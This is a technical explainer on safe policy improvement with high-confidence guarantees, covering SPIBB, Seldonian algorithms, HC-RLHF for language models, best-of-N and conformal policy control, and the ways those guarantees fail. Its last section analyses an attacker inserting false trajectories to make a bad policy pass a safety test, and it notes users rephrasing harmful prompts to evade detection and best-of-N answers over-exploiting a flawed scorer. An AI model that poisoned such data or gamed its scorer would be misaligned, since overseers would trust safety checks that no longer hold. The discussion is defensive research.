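Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a 5×5 grid with four actions, γ = 0.95 and returns between 0 and 1. The old policy earned 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. They generated 100,000 data sets and measured the average return over all runs and over the worst 1%. An ordinary algorithm improved the overall average but fairly often produced disastrous policies, because it relied on actions that occurred only once or twice in the data. SPIBB's worst runs were no worse than the old policy, except slightly when N was small and there were only ten trajectories. The 2015 algorithm was nearly safe but stayed further from the optimum than SPIBB. They reported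 its results at its best-performing setting, which they give as δ = 0.9, so the comparison is little evidence of how it behaves at δ = 0.05.

SPIBB is also easier to use for long episodes. Importance sampling can need exponentially more data as episodes get longer, while SPIBB's slack grows linearly with the planning horizon 1/(1−γ) if V_max is fixed. Unlike importance sampling, however, SPIBB needs a finite set of situations for its model. A neural-network version avoids this requirement by measuring how similar situations are, but it has no formal guarantee. In a simulated helicopter task, its policies were better on average than the old policy, while the standard algorithm's were worse.

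A variant of SPIBB is also allowed to reduce the probability of a rare action that looks bad. It did better in most of the experiments but has no proof of safety. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) relaxes the rule further and reports better average and worst-case results than SPIBB with N = 10.

SPIBB's theorem does little to explain its good results on the grid. With N = 10 and δ = 0.05, the first term of ζ is about 181, but returns can differ by at most 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would require about 33 million observations of every action that the new policy changes. In practice, researchers choose N by experiment.

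The method by Sharma and colleagues has a tighter bound. It changes the policy only in situations where some action occurs at least N times and has an estimated value at least as high as the old policy's. Everywhere else it outputs "DEFER", and the existing decision-maker chooses. The slack is

$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\ln\frac{C}{\delta}}$$

where C is the number of situation-action pairs that occur at least N times. For the same grid, even if all 100 pairs occur that often, the slack is about a tenth of SPIBB's:

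| N | SPIBB, before subtracting the predicted gain | Sharma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 181 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 18 | 1.7 |
| 100,000 | 1.8 | 0.17 |
| 10 million | 0.18 | 0.02 |

On records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, the method deferred to the doctors more than 95% of the time. It was the only method tested whose estimated return was higher than the doctors', though the estimate came from past data rather than a trial. It proposed so few changes that doctors could review them one by one. Deferring, like returning No Solution Found, requires somebody who can make an acceptable decision.

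### Pooling data and shielding the fallback

*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* presents two techniques that reduce the number of situations in which SPIBB must keep the old policy. The first pools observations from situations that a user knows share the same probabilities. On an icy grid, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same on many squares. Twenty such squares with 15 observations each provide 300 observations, enough to pass a threshold of 200. The second technique removes an action before looking at any data if its best possible outcome is worse than the worst possible outcome of another action.

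The study compared these techniques with SPIBB in five environments, with 1,024 repetitions each. Pooling reduced the data needed by more than a factor of 100 on a grid and in rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. Removing actions also reduced it by about a factor of 100 in the two environments where it applied. A more thorough way of finding actions to remove was too slow. One solver took six hours to establish that one action had to be kept, and another stopped without an answer after twelve.

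Pooling made the worst runs worse in three environments, because one wrong estimate then affects many situations. Some policies earned less than the old one, and although all losses stayed within the guarantee, in a simulated taxi problem the guarantee allowed a loss of about 2,895. In rock-paper-scissors, raising N from 200 to 1,000 reduced the allowed loss from 41 to 19 and made the bad runs less severe.

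SPIBB protects users only if its fallback, the old policy, is safe. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* corrects the old policy too. The user lists the unsafe states, the target states and the transitions that can occur. The algorithm uses the record to compute an interval for the probability of each transition, then the worst-case chance that each action leads to an unsafe state before a target. If this chance is too high, a *shield* blocks the action in both the old policy and the new one. All the intervals are correct at the same time with a chosen probability, 90% in the experiments.

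The experiments covered four environments with 1,000 runs each. Shielding helped most when data were scarce, and shielded and unshielded policies performed similarly with large data sets. In a simplified Pacman game with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every data size. In a frozen-lake crossing task, shielded policies almost never had a negative return, which would have meant a risk of falling into a hole.

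With little data, the shield depends heavily on what the user already knows. The frozen lake has 64 squares, four actions and up to three outcomes per action. Ten observations of an action give intervals of about ±0.7 around each estimated probability under the study's formula, so the intervals rule out few values. The shield can then distinguish actions mainly by which transitions are possible. It may also block a rewarding action whose actual risk is small. If every action in some state is too risky, the algorithm permits those closest to the limit, and the safety guarantee no longer holds there.

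## Can the same guarantee be given for language models and for limits on harm?

So far, every minimum has applied to a return, which the user wants to be high. Many users also want to keep something low, such as the share of patients with a dangerous side effect or the harmfulness of a chatbot's answers. Call this quantity the *cost* C, and suppose that its expected value must be at most τ. Since

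$$\mathbb{E}[C]\le\tau \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}[1-C]\ge 1-\tau$$

a ceiling on expected cost is a floor on expected return with the sign reversed. If costs lie between 0 and 1, the user can define the return as 1 − C and set J_min to 1 − τ. A hospital that wants at most 2% of patients to suffer the side effect would set J_min to 0.98. The algorithm and its proof stay the same.

The user should reverse the sign of the cost C, by using 1 − C as the return, before weighting and clipping. Suppose one of 400 recorded trajectories has a cost of 1 and an importance weight of 40, and the others have no cost. The estimated cost of the new policy is 40/400, or 10%. Clipping the weighted costs at 4.5 would reduce this estimate to about 1%, which hides most of the harm. Clipping the weighted values of 1 − C makes the policy look worse than it is, so the lower bound stays valid.

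### The Seldonian framework

The 2015 algorithm uses the expected return both to rank policies and to decide which ones are acceptable. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, the 2017 preprint described earlier, separates these two roles. The algorithm searches for the solution that does best on its main objective, subject to the user's requirement g ≤ 0, where g can be any measure of undesirable behaviour:

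$$\Pr\big(g(A(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

"No Solution Found" (NSF) counts as acceptable, so this is the same guarantee as before.

Thomas and five co-authors published the framework in a 2019 *Science* paper, *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. They call such algorithms *Seldonian*. Thomas said in a UMass Amherst news release that the name comes from Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction.

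The user doesn't have to know which policies are harmful, but must be able to recognise harm in a trajectory. For example, the user can define a second return r′ that is −1 if something undesirable happened and 0 otherwise, and set

$$g(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[r'\mid\pi_{\text{old}}]-\mathbb{E}[r'\mid\pi]$$

A policy then meets the limit if it causes the undesirable outcome no more often than the old policy does. The framework does not protect against harm the user did not think of.

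The usual alternative is to subtract a penalty for harm from the main objective, but the user then has to guess how large the penalty should be. Thomas and his co-authors demonstrated this difficulty by predicting university grades from the entrance exam scores of 43,303 Brazilian students. Standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, and the average errors differed by about 0.27 grade points. A small penalty on this gap left it at 0.26, and one ten times larger reduced it to 0.04. The Seldonian algorithm, with a limit of 0.05 and no penalty to tune, produced a gap of 0.03, though its predictions were slightly less accurate overall.

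As with returns, exact bounds need more data than t-tests. On an artificial version of the same problem, the algorithm with an exact bound needed about 500,000 examples to return a solution more than half the time. The version with a t-test needed about 1,500, and its error rate stayed below δ.

### Insulin doses for a simulated patient

The preprint's main demonstration in reinforcement learning concerns type 1 diabetes. Before each meal, a patient injects insulin according to the formula

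$$\text{dose}=\frac{\text{blood sugar}-\text{target}}{CF}+\frac{\text{carbohydrate in the meal}}{CR}$$

A doctor chooses CF and CR for each patient. With a blood sugar of 180, a target of 108, a meal of 60 grams, CF = 12 and CR = 10, the dose is 12 units. Lower values of CF and CR increase the dose. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, which is harmful over time. Too much can push it dangerously low, and severe lows can triple a patient's five-year mortality rate.

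Thomas and his co-authors used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials, and chose one virtual adult. In their scenario, the doctor gives a range for each setting (8.5 to 11 for CR and 10 to 15 for CF), and the program draws new values from these ranges every day, so each day is one trajectory. The algorithm then looks for a smaller region of settings that works better, considering 27 candidates that each cover a quarter of the original region.

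The main reward penalises both high and low blood sugar, while the second return penalises only low blood sugar. The limit is that the expected second return must not fall below its value under the doctor's original ranges. The error probability δ was 0.05.

This design avoids the huge importance weights of long episodes because the program makes only one random choice per day. The algorithm can evaluate a candidate region by averaging the results from the days when the settings fell inside it, about 45 out of 180. A model of a similar virtual patient reduces the noise in these averages. Without splitting the data, the algorithm computes 27 lower bounds for the candidates and one upper bound for the original region, each with an error probability of 0.05/28, or about 0.0018.

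For comparison, a standard algorithm chose the candidate with the highest estimated main return and ignored the separate limit. The experiment repeated both procedures 200 times:

| | Standard algorithm | Seldonian algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Returned new settings | always | sometimes after one month of data, almost always after six |
| Made low blood sugar worse | often with little data, in at most about 5% of trials from 75 days on | never |

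The Seldonian algorithm began to return new settings frequently after 100 to 150 days. The guarantee therefore required one to three months of extra data. The total of three to six months matches the usual time between visits to a specialist. Without the model of the similar patient, the algorithm sometimes returned settings that made low blood sugar worse, but in well under 5% of trials.

No errors in 200 trials means the true error rate for that patient and amount of data is probably below 1.5%. This is weak evidence about other patients, and the guarantee is approximate because it relies on a t-test. The limit also applies to an average penalty, which starts when blood sugar falls below 6 millimoles per litre. A healthy reading of 5 has a penalty of 0.2, and a dangerous reading of 3 has a penalty of 1.8. A new policy could therefore cause more dangerous readings and still meet the limit,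 if it also prevented enough mild dips.

The Seldonian Toolkit tutorial *Seldonian reinforcement learning for safe diabetes treatment* repeats the idea with an open-source simulator and another virtual patient. It sets a minimum of −5.4 for the second return, which was the average over 5,000 simulated days under the original settings. At first, the search could choose a region of any size, and it shrank the region until it contained only a few days of data. A few lucky days could make such a region look good, so the developers fixed the size at one third of the original area. They describe the example as a proof of concept and say nobody should use it to change their own treatment.

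### When more data does not make the simple method safe

A standard algorithm may become safe once it has enough data, as the insulin experiment suggests, but this depends on whether the reward and the limit favour the same policies. The teamwork study by Zorzi and colleagues included both situations.

In the food-collecting game, the limit was a minimum on the expected return itself. The policy with the highest expected return also met that minimum, so the simple method became safe with enough data.

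In another game, three players earn a large reward if they all choose the same action several times in a row, and the limit applied to how often they agreed. A policy can earn more reward while agreeing less often with its teammates. The method that used only reward chose an unacceptable policy in 10% to 25% of runs, depending on the amount of data. Zorzi and colleagues' Seldonian algorithm never did. In two-player blackjack, which also had a limit on agreement, it rarely chose an unacceptable policy with the t-test and very little data, and never with the exact bound.

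More data makes reward estimates more accurate, but if the unacceptable policy earns the highest reward, a method that ignores the limit will choose that policy more reliably.

### HC-RLHF

A language model is also a policy. The situation is a user's prompt, the action is the model's whole response, and each trajectory contains one decision. Developers often train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write responses that the second model scores highly.

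A single score for both helpfulness and harmlessness forces the developer to trade one against the other. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, trains a *reward model* for helpfulness and a *cost model* for harmfulness, and maximises the average reward while trying to keep the average cost at or below a limit. It gives no probability that the trained model meets the limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add such a guarantee. Their method, HC-RLHF, works as follows:

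1. Train the reward model on comparisons of which response is more helpful, and the cost model on comparisons of which is more harmful.
2. Divide a set of prompts into one part for training and one part for the safety test.
3. Train the language model to earn a high reward under a deliberately strict cost limit.
4. Have the trained model answer the held-out prompts, and score its responses with the cost model.
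5. Use a t-test to compute an upper confidence bound on the average cost. Return the model if the bound is at most τ, and NSF otherwise.

Unlike the 2015 algorithm, this method needs no importance weights. The cost model replaces the human reaction, so the developer can run the new policy and score its responses before any user sees them. The guarantee therefore applies to the cost model's scores, which may differ from real harm.

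**The cost scale.** Both scoring models use the Bradley–Terry formula. If response y has cost C(y) and response z has cost C(z), the predicted probability that a person finds y more harmful is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(C(y)-C(z))}}$$

A cost difference of 2 gives a probability of 88%. Only differences matter, so adding 5 to every cost would fit the comparisons equally well. Safe RLHF adds training terms that push the costs of harmful responses up and those of harmless ones down. HC-RLHF leaves these terms out, so a limit such as τ = 0 has no fixed meaning. To choose a sensible limit, a developer should first score some responses that people consider acceptable.

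**The strict limit in training.** Let C̄ and s be the mean and standard deviation of the costs. The safety test with n prompts requires

$$\bar C+t_{1-\delta,n-1}\frac{s}{\sqrt n}\le\tau$$

During training, the method instead requires

$$\bar C+\left(4\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,B-1}}{\sqrt B}+2\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,n-1}}{\sqrt n}\right)s\le\tau$$

where B is the number of responses in each training batch. The factors 4 and 2 are the values that Chittepu and colleagues found to work well. If the average cost breaks this limit, the training gives more weight to cost and less to reward, and it shifts the weight back when the limit holds. A further penalty keeps the model close to the one it started from.

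Suppose s is 5, τ is 0, δ is 0.1, the test has 4,000 prompts and each batch has 128 responses. The test then requires an average cost of about −0.10 or less, while the training limit is about −2.5, so a model that meets the training limit will almost certainly pass. With only 100 prompts, the test would require about −0.65 or less.

The proof follows the 2015 argument and makes the t-test's usual assumption of a normal distribution. The paper also gives a version that uses Hoeffding's inequality for costs whose range is known. Its pseudocode mistakenly compares the upper bound on the cost with 0 instead of the limit τ, which would make the test too lenient when τ is negative. The proof also concludes at one point that the candidate model is safe with probability 1−δ, which is more than such a test can guarantee.

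### What the HC-RLHF experiments tested

Chittepu and colleagues measured how often the method returns an unsafe model by training a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) 30 times. Each run used 1,000 training examples resampled from a larger set, with τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. None of the 30 returned models broke the limit on a large set of other prompts.

All 30 candidates also passed the safety test, so the method would have returned the same 30 models without it. The experiment is evidence that strict training produces models well within the limit, but not that the test catches models that break it. Checking the test would require candidates with an average cost above the limit, which a developer could produce by removing the strict limit from training.

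A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at five limits. It used a model with 3 billion parameters, 72,000 training examples and 4,000 examples for the safety test. Each method had one trial at each limit:

| Limit τ on average cost | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | met | met | met | broken | broken |
| HC-RLHF | met | met | met | met | met |

Safe RLHF trains the model to meet the limit itself, so a small error in training can leave the average cost above it. HC-RLHF uses a target well below the limit. As Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge, one trial per limit is too few to show how often either method fails. A developer could run the safety test on a model trained with Safe RLHF, since the proof allows any kind of training. At −9 and −12, the test would probably have returned NSF.

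The stricter limit did not make the responses less helpful. GPT-4 judged the two 3-billion-parameter models' responses to 100 new prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's response more helpful on 55 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 30, with 15 ties. For harmlessness, it rated HC-RLHF's response better on 46 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 29, with 25 ties. The comparison used one trained model from each method, so chance in training may explain part of the difference.

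A limit on the average cost also permits some harmful responses. In the main comparison with Safe RLHF, the cost model classed 1% to 3% of HC-RLHF's responses as unsafe. To limit this share, a developer can define the cost as 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other. With an exact method and δ = 0.05, a limit of 1% then requires at least 299 test prompts, the same number as the minimum return of 0.99 earlier.

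### Choosing how many answers to sample

A company that uses a language model through another firm's interface usually can't retrain it, but can use *best-of-N* sampling, in which the model writes N answers and the user sees the one that a scoring rule ranks highest. A larger N helps only as long as the scoring rule is right, because as N grows, the top-ranked answer is more likely to be one that the rule scores too highly.

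*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (October 2026) describes a way to use recorded answers to choose N. Each record contains one prompt, one answer and its true reward, such as a user's feedback. The old policy uses N = 1. Ordinary importance sampling would need the probability that the model writes each answer, which many interfaces don't provide.

The method uses the answer's rank instead. Let F be the probability that a fresh answer to the same prompt scores lower than the recorded one. An answer wins against N−1 others with probability F^(N−1), and it could be any of the N. If no two answers have the same score, its importance weight is therefore

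$$w=N\,F^{\,N-1}$$

With N = 4, an answer that beats 90% of the others has a weight of 2.9, and one that beats half of them has a weight of 0.5. The company can estimate F by sampling and scoring more answers to the same prompt, without learning their true rewards. The weight never exceeds N, however long the answer is.

The method combines these weights with predicted rewards to estimate how much each N improves on N = 1. It then computes a lower confidence bound on each improvement, corrected for comparing several values of N on the same data. It selects the N with the highest lower bound if that bound is positive, and N = 1 otherwise.

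The probability that the chosen N is worse than N = 1 is at most δ plus an extra error. The theorem shows that this error approaches zero as the number of records grows, but does not give its size for a particular number of records. The guarantee is therefore asymptotic, and belongs with the approximate methods. In an artificial test with N = 256, the method's 95% intervals contained the true value 94.0% of the time, compared with 88.7% for intervals based on the weights alone, so the extra error can matter.

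The main test used school mathematics problems, three language models and two scoring rules. With the weaker scoring rule, the average score kept rising with N, while the share of correct answers rose and then fell. For one of the models, always taking the highest-scoring of 256 answers often did worse than taking a single answer. Choosing the N with the highest estimated reward worked much better, and the rule with lower bounds made the fewest harmful choices. The method is less precise for large N because the recorded data contain few of the top-scoring answers that a policy with large N would choose.

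### Conformal Policy Control

The methods above either accept a policy or reject it. Conformal Policy Control (Prinster et al., March 2026) instead changes a new policy until its expected loss is acceptable, where the expectation is also taken over the data.

The user supplies a safe policy π₀, a new policy π that may be unsafe, and a limit α on the expected loss. The method limits how much more often than π₀ the deployed policy may choose any action:

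$$\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\min\big(\pi(a\mid s),\;\beta\,\pi_0(a\mid s)\big)$$

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and only the third is harmful, with a loss of 1. The safe policy chooses them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the new policy with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7.

| β | First answer | Second answer | Third answer (expected loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
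| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

As β increases, the policy changes from the safe one to the new one. If α is 0.3, β can be at most about 1.3. In practice the user doesn't know the losses of all possible answers, so the method estimates the expected loss for each β by reweighting losses recorded under earlier policies. It adds one imaginary observation with the worst possible loss as a safety margin. Starting with the smallest β, it increases β as long as the estimate stays within α.

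The deployed policy's expected loss is then at most

$$\alpha+\max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon$$

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the chosen β changes when one observation changes. With α = 0.1, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, the limit is 0.118. The proof requires exact weights, which are too slow to compute, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them in practice. It also assumes that the safe policy's own expected loss is at most α.

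In experiments on selecting training data, the method kept the rate of violations at the chosen limit of 0.2 on three data sets while prediction errors fell. In another experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial problem modelled on protein design. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals became unusable. Some limits on the share of unusable proposals led to better designs, because the program wasted fewer attempts. But the limits that helped were above 0.6, so this result is weak evidence of how the method would perform under the strict limits a user would set on harm.

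### A limit on the average, or a limit on the chance of a bad policy

Let R be the true expected loss of the policy that a method returns. R is random because it depends on the data. A Seldonian algorithm guarantees that R exceeds a limit τ with probability at most δ, while Conformal Policy Control guarantees that the average of R is at most about α. Each guarantee implies a weaker version of the other.

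If losses lie between 0 and 1, and the policy used after NSF also meets the limit, the Seldonian guarantee implies

$$\mathbb{E}[R]\le\tau+\delta(1-\tau)$$

With τ = δ = 0.05, the average is at most 0.0975. In the other direction, Markov's inequality gives

$$\Pr(R\ge\tau)\le\frac{\alpha}{\tau}$$

To ensure that R reaches 0.05 with probability at most 0.05, a user of an average guarantee would have to set α to 0.0025.

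Limiting the average usually leaves more room for improvement than limiting the probability of exceeding a threshold. Prinster and colleagues saw this when they removed doubtful claims from a chatbot's medical answers. Their related method kept the average share of false claims within the set limit. It also retained at least as many true claims as a method that controls the probability of exceeding that limit, and often many more.

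The average suits a company that updates its policy every week, because many good weeks can make up for a bad one. A hospital that adopts one treatment policy for years gets only one draw of R, so it has more reason to limit the probability that the draw is bad.

Conformal Policy Control can also use a policy that would fail a safety test. A user who wants the stronger guarantee could apply the method to the training data to find a suitable β, then test the resulting policy on held-out data.

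## What can make the guarantee false in practice?

The proof behind the safety test assumes a fixed environment, correct records and a return that measures what the user cares about. If any of these assumptions is false, the algorithm can return a bad policy with probability far above δ, and that probability usually increases with more data.

### An environment that changes

Thomas and colleagues assume that the new policy will run in the same environment that produced the data. On the website, new visitors must have the same mix of interests as the recorded visitors and respond to advertisements in the same way. If they don't, the guarantee is only approximate. Advertisers commonly retrain their policies every day for this reason.

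Suppose a candidate's expected return was 0.68 while the company recorded its data, but falls to 0.64, below the J_min of 0.66, by the time the policy runs. The returns have a standard deviation of 0.20, and the safety test is a t-test with δ = 0.05. The candidate passes about 64% of the time with 400 test trajectories and about 99% of the time with 1,600, because the extra data only makes the estimate of the past return more precise.

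If the user knows that the expected return can fall by at most d, the remedy is to test against J_min + d. Here d is 0.04, so the candidate has to reach 0.70. But d is hard to find. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) shows that a limit on how fast the environment changes does not help much. Suppose the probabilities of the next situation change by a total of at most 0.01 between episodes, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the discount factor is 0.95. By the paper's theorem, the expected return can then change by up to 3.8 per episode on a scale from −20 to 20, so after eleven episodes it could be anywhere on the scale.

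They assume instead that each policy's expected return follows a smooth trend over time. Their algorithm, SPIN, tests a candidate as follows:

1. For each past episode, use per-decision importance sampling to estimate what the candidate would have earned.
2. Fit a smooth curve to these estimates and extend it to a chosen future episode.
3. Flip the signs of the fitting errors at random, refit the curve, and repeat this many times to measure how uncertain the forecast is.
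4. Do the same for the existing policy, and adopt the candidate only if its lower bound is above the existing policy's upper bound. Each bound has an error probability of δ/2.

Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated recommendation system in which users' interests vary with the seasons. They compared it with an algorithm that has a safety test but ignores change, and with one that forecasts the trend but has no safety test. With a target of 5%, the algorithms chose a policy worse than the existing one this often:

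| Speed of change | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety test, ignores change | 0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| Forecast, no safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |
| SPIN | 0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |

The algorithm that does not account for change made the most errors when change was slow. Fast change makes the estimated returns vary more, which widens the margins, so the algorithm keeps the old policy more often. Slow change leaves the margins narrow, so the algorithm is more likely to update the policy when it should not. SPIN also gained more than this algorithm whenever the environment changed, but less when it did not.

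SPIN's error rate slightly exceeded 5% at the two higher speeds. Its guarantee holds only as the number of episodes goes to infinity, and SPIN reuses test data. The guarantee also covers only one chosen future episode, so a policy that is acceptable next week may not be next month. It assumes a smooth trend, which excludes sudden breaks such as damage to a robot. It also assumes that the policy's own actions don't cause the change, which excludes an advertising policy that gradually tires its audience.

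For a language model, the environment includes the prompts people send. Chittepu and colleagues warn that harmful prompts may become more common after deployment, or that users may rephrase them to evade detection. Suppose a model's responses have an average harm score of 10 on harmful prompts and −1 on all others, and the limit on the overall average is 0. If 1% of prompts are harmful, the average is −0.89. If the share rises to 10%, the average is 0.1, and the same model exceeds the limit.

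### New patients and simulated robots

A policy may also have to work in an environment that produced no data, such as a new patient's body. *High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas, Chandak and colleagues, 2021) gives guarantees for this case, assuming that the new environment and the training environments are random draws from the same distribution.

This assumption treats each patient, rather than each day of treatment, as one independent observation. A hospital with 1,000 days of records from each of ten patients has only ten observations of how patients differ. By the earlier calculation, no exact method could certify an average return of 0.9 across patients at δ = 0.05 with data from fewer than 29 patients. The assumption fails if the recorded patients are unrepresentative, for example because the hospital admits only severe cases.

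Robot developers often test a policy in a simulator, where they can run it directly and need no importance weights. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, first compute bounds that assume a perfect simulator, then work out what happens when it is imperfect. They measure the mismatch by the largest amount η by which the simulator overstates the probability that the cost stays below some level. If the developer ran n simulations and chose an error probability δ, the bound on the real expected cost is wrong with probability at most

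$$e^{-2n(\varepsilon-\eta)^2}, \qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For δ = 0.05, this gives:

| Simulations | η = 0 | η = 0.01 | η = 0.02 | η = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 8% | 12% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 19% | 50% | no limit |

More simulations weaken the guarantee because the margin ε shrinks while the mismatch η stays the same.

To restore the error probability, the developer replaces ε with ε + η when computing the bound. For returns between 0 and 1, the ordinary bound treats the highest-earning fraction ε of the runs as if they had earned 0, and the robust bound does the same for a fraction ε + η. If all 100 simulated runs earn 0.80, the lower bound is 0.70 for a perfect simulator and 0.66 for η = 0.05.

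Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that η may be hard to specify. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, estimate a related gap from data, with a formal guarantee, and design a controller that allows for it. However, this gap is between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator. The gap between the simulator and the real robot remains, and detecting it requires data from the real robot.

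### Corrupted records

The safety test also assumes that the trajectories happened as recorded. *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Ozisik and Thomas, 2020) points out that medical data may come from handwritten notes that software misreads, or from an insulin pump with the wrong settings. It analyses the worst case, in which an attacker who knows the algorithm and the data adds k false trajectories to make a bad policy pass. A test that withstands such an attack also withstands k accidental errors.

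Experiments on a small grid and a diabetes simulator used 1,500 genuine trajectories, a policy worse than the existing one, and a test based on Hoeffding's inequality. With weighted importance sampling, one false trajectory was enough to make the bad policy pass almost every time, whereas ordinary importance sampling required 49.

Weighted importance sampling is fragile because it divides by the sum of the weights. If one trajectory has a weight of a million and the other 1,500 have a combined weight of 1,500, that trajectory accounts for 99.8% of the total weight in the estimate.

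With ordinary importance sampling, the bad policy passed only after 49 false trajectories were added, because Hoeffding's inequality gives a wide margin. Let b be the largest possible weighted return. Adding k false trajectories to n real ones can raise the average by at most bk/(n+k), and the margin is b√(ln(1/δ)/(2(n+k))). Both are proportional to b, so when b is very large, the bad policy passes once k is roughly √(n ln(1/δ)/2). For n = 1,500 and δ = 0.05, the exact condition gives 49, or 3.2% of the enlarged record. For n = 150,000, about 475 are enough, or 0.3%. This apparent robustness has little practical value, because a test with a margin that wide would also reject almost every good policy.

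Ozisik and Thomas propose an algorithm called Panacea, which limits the damage by capping the importance weights. The user states the largest number k of corrupted trajectories and the largest rise r in the lower bound that these may cause. With ordinary importance sampling, Panacea caps the weights at

$$c=\frac{r}{\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2(n+k)}}+\frac{k}{n+k}}$$

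For n = 1,500, δ = 0.05 and r = 0.1, the cap is about 148 for one corrupted trajectory, 15 for ten and 3 for fifty. If the user also raises J_min by r, the error probability is again at most δ.

With r = 0.1 and ordinary importance sampling, even 150 false trajectories did not make the bad policy pass in either experiment. With r = 0.01 and weighted importance sampling, making it pass in the diabetes simulator took 65 false trajectories instead of one. But Panacea received the true number of false trajectories in these experiments. A real user would have to estimate that number, for example from the known error rate of the software that processes the records. A lower cap also makes refusals more common.

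The 2015 clipped bound already limits the effect of each trajectory. In the earlier example with 400 visitors and a threshold of 4.5, one false trajectory can raise the average by at most about 0.011. But ten could raise it by about 0.11, and the user would not know to allow for this. False trajectories in the data used to set the threshold could also raise the threshold.

### Wrong action probabilities

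An importance weight divides by the probability that the behaviour policy gave to each recorded action. If the logged probability is too low, the weight is too large. Suppose the behaviour policy showed group A with probability 0.5 on each of two visits, but the logged probability is 0.4. The new policy always shows group A, and every visitor who sees A twice has a return of 0.5.

| | Correct log (0.5) | Wrong log (0.4) |
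|---|---|---|
| Weight of a visitor who saw A twice | 1/0.5² = 4 | 1/0.4² = 6.25 |
| Share of such visitors | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Average weight over all visitors | 1 | 1.56 |
| Average estimate of the new policy's return | 0.50 | 0.78 |

With J_min = 0.6, the bad policy passes almost every time once there is enough data. The error also grows with episode length. Over ten visits, the average weight would be 1.25¹⁰, or about 9.3.

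A log that overstates the probability makes the estimate too low, which can cause a refusal but not a bad policy. If the log understates the probability for group A as 0.4, it probably overstates the probability for group B as 0.6, so the estimates are too high for policies that favour A and too low for policies that favour B. These errors do not cancel out, because the search selects the policy with the best estimate and so tends to choose one whose estimate is too high.

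The best remedy is to record each probability when the choice is made, along with any later change, such as a nurse overriding the program. Chandak and colleagues warn that estimating missing probabilities from the data can introduce bias and cause more safety violations.

A user can also check whether the average weight is close to 1. With 1,000 visitors in the example, it would be about 1.56 with a standard error of 0.09, which clearly indicates an error. An average below 1 may be harmless, since it also occurs when the new policy takes actions that the old one never took. The check is weak for long episodes because a few trajectories determine the average.

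Such errors arise easily in language models, even when software records every probability. A language model writes a response one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers often generate responses with one program and train the model with another. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the two programs give the same token different probabilities, even with identical model weights, because they use different numerical precision and do calculations in a different order. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that the difference is small on average but can reach 1.0 for a few tokens, which means that one program gives the token a probability near 1 and the other gives it a probability near 0.

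A larger error can come from *top-p sampling*, which removes the least likely tokens before each choice and scales up the probabilities of the rest. If the removed tokens had a total probability of 0.1 at every choice, each remaining token would be 11% more likely than under the model's original probabilities. Logging the original probabilities would then make the weight of a 20-token response about eight times too large. According to *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the sampling program should report the distribution it actually drew the token from.

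The corrections in these three papers are meant for training, which often reweights tokens individually. A safety test based on importance sampling must instead multiply the ratios of all the tokens in a response, so small errors compound. HC-RLHF avoids this problem because it doesn't need importance weights.

### A return that measures the wrong thing

The algorithm can satisfy the guarantee and still return a policy the user would reject. If a website's reward counts only clicks, the algorithm may return a policy that favours misleading advertisements. The policy's expected return is above J_min, so a better bound or more data would not help.

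When a learned model scores harm, its scores may be wrong even if the user knows exactly what counts as harm. Chittepu and colleagues used HC-RLHF's own cost model to measure how often the method returned an unsafe model, so any type of harm that the cost model misses would not have counted toward that failure rate.

Some evidence suggests that cost models make such mistakes. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports that the cost model of Safe RLHF "largely fails" a benchmark designed to test whether a model judges the meaning of a response. The paper proposes a competing cost model, so the comparison is not independent. HC-RLHF trains its cost model on the same preference data as Safe RLHF but with a simpler objective, so the result suggests a risk for HC-RLHF but does not measure it.

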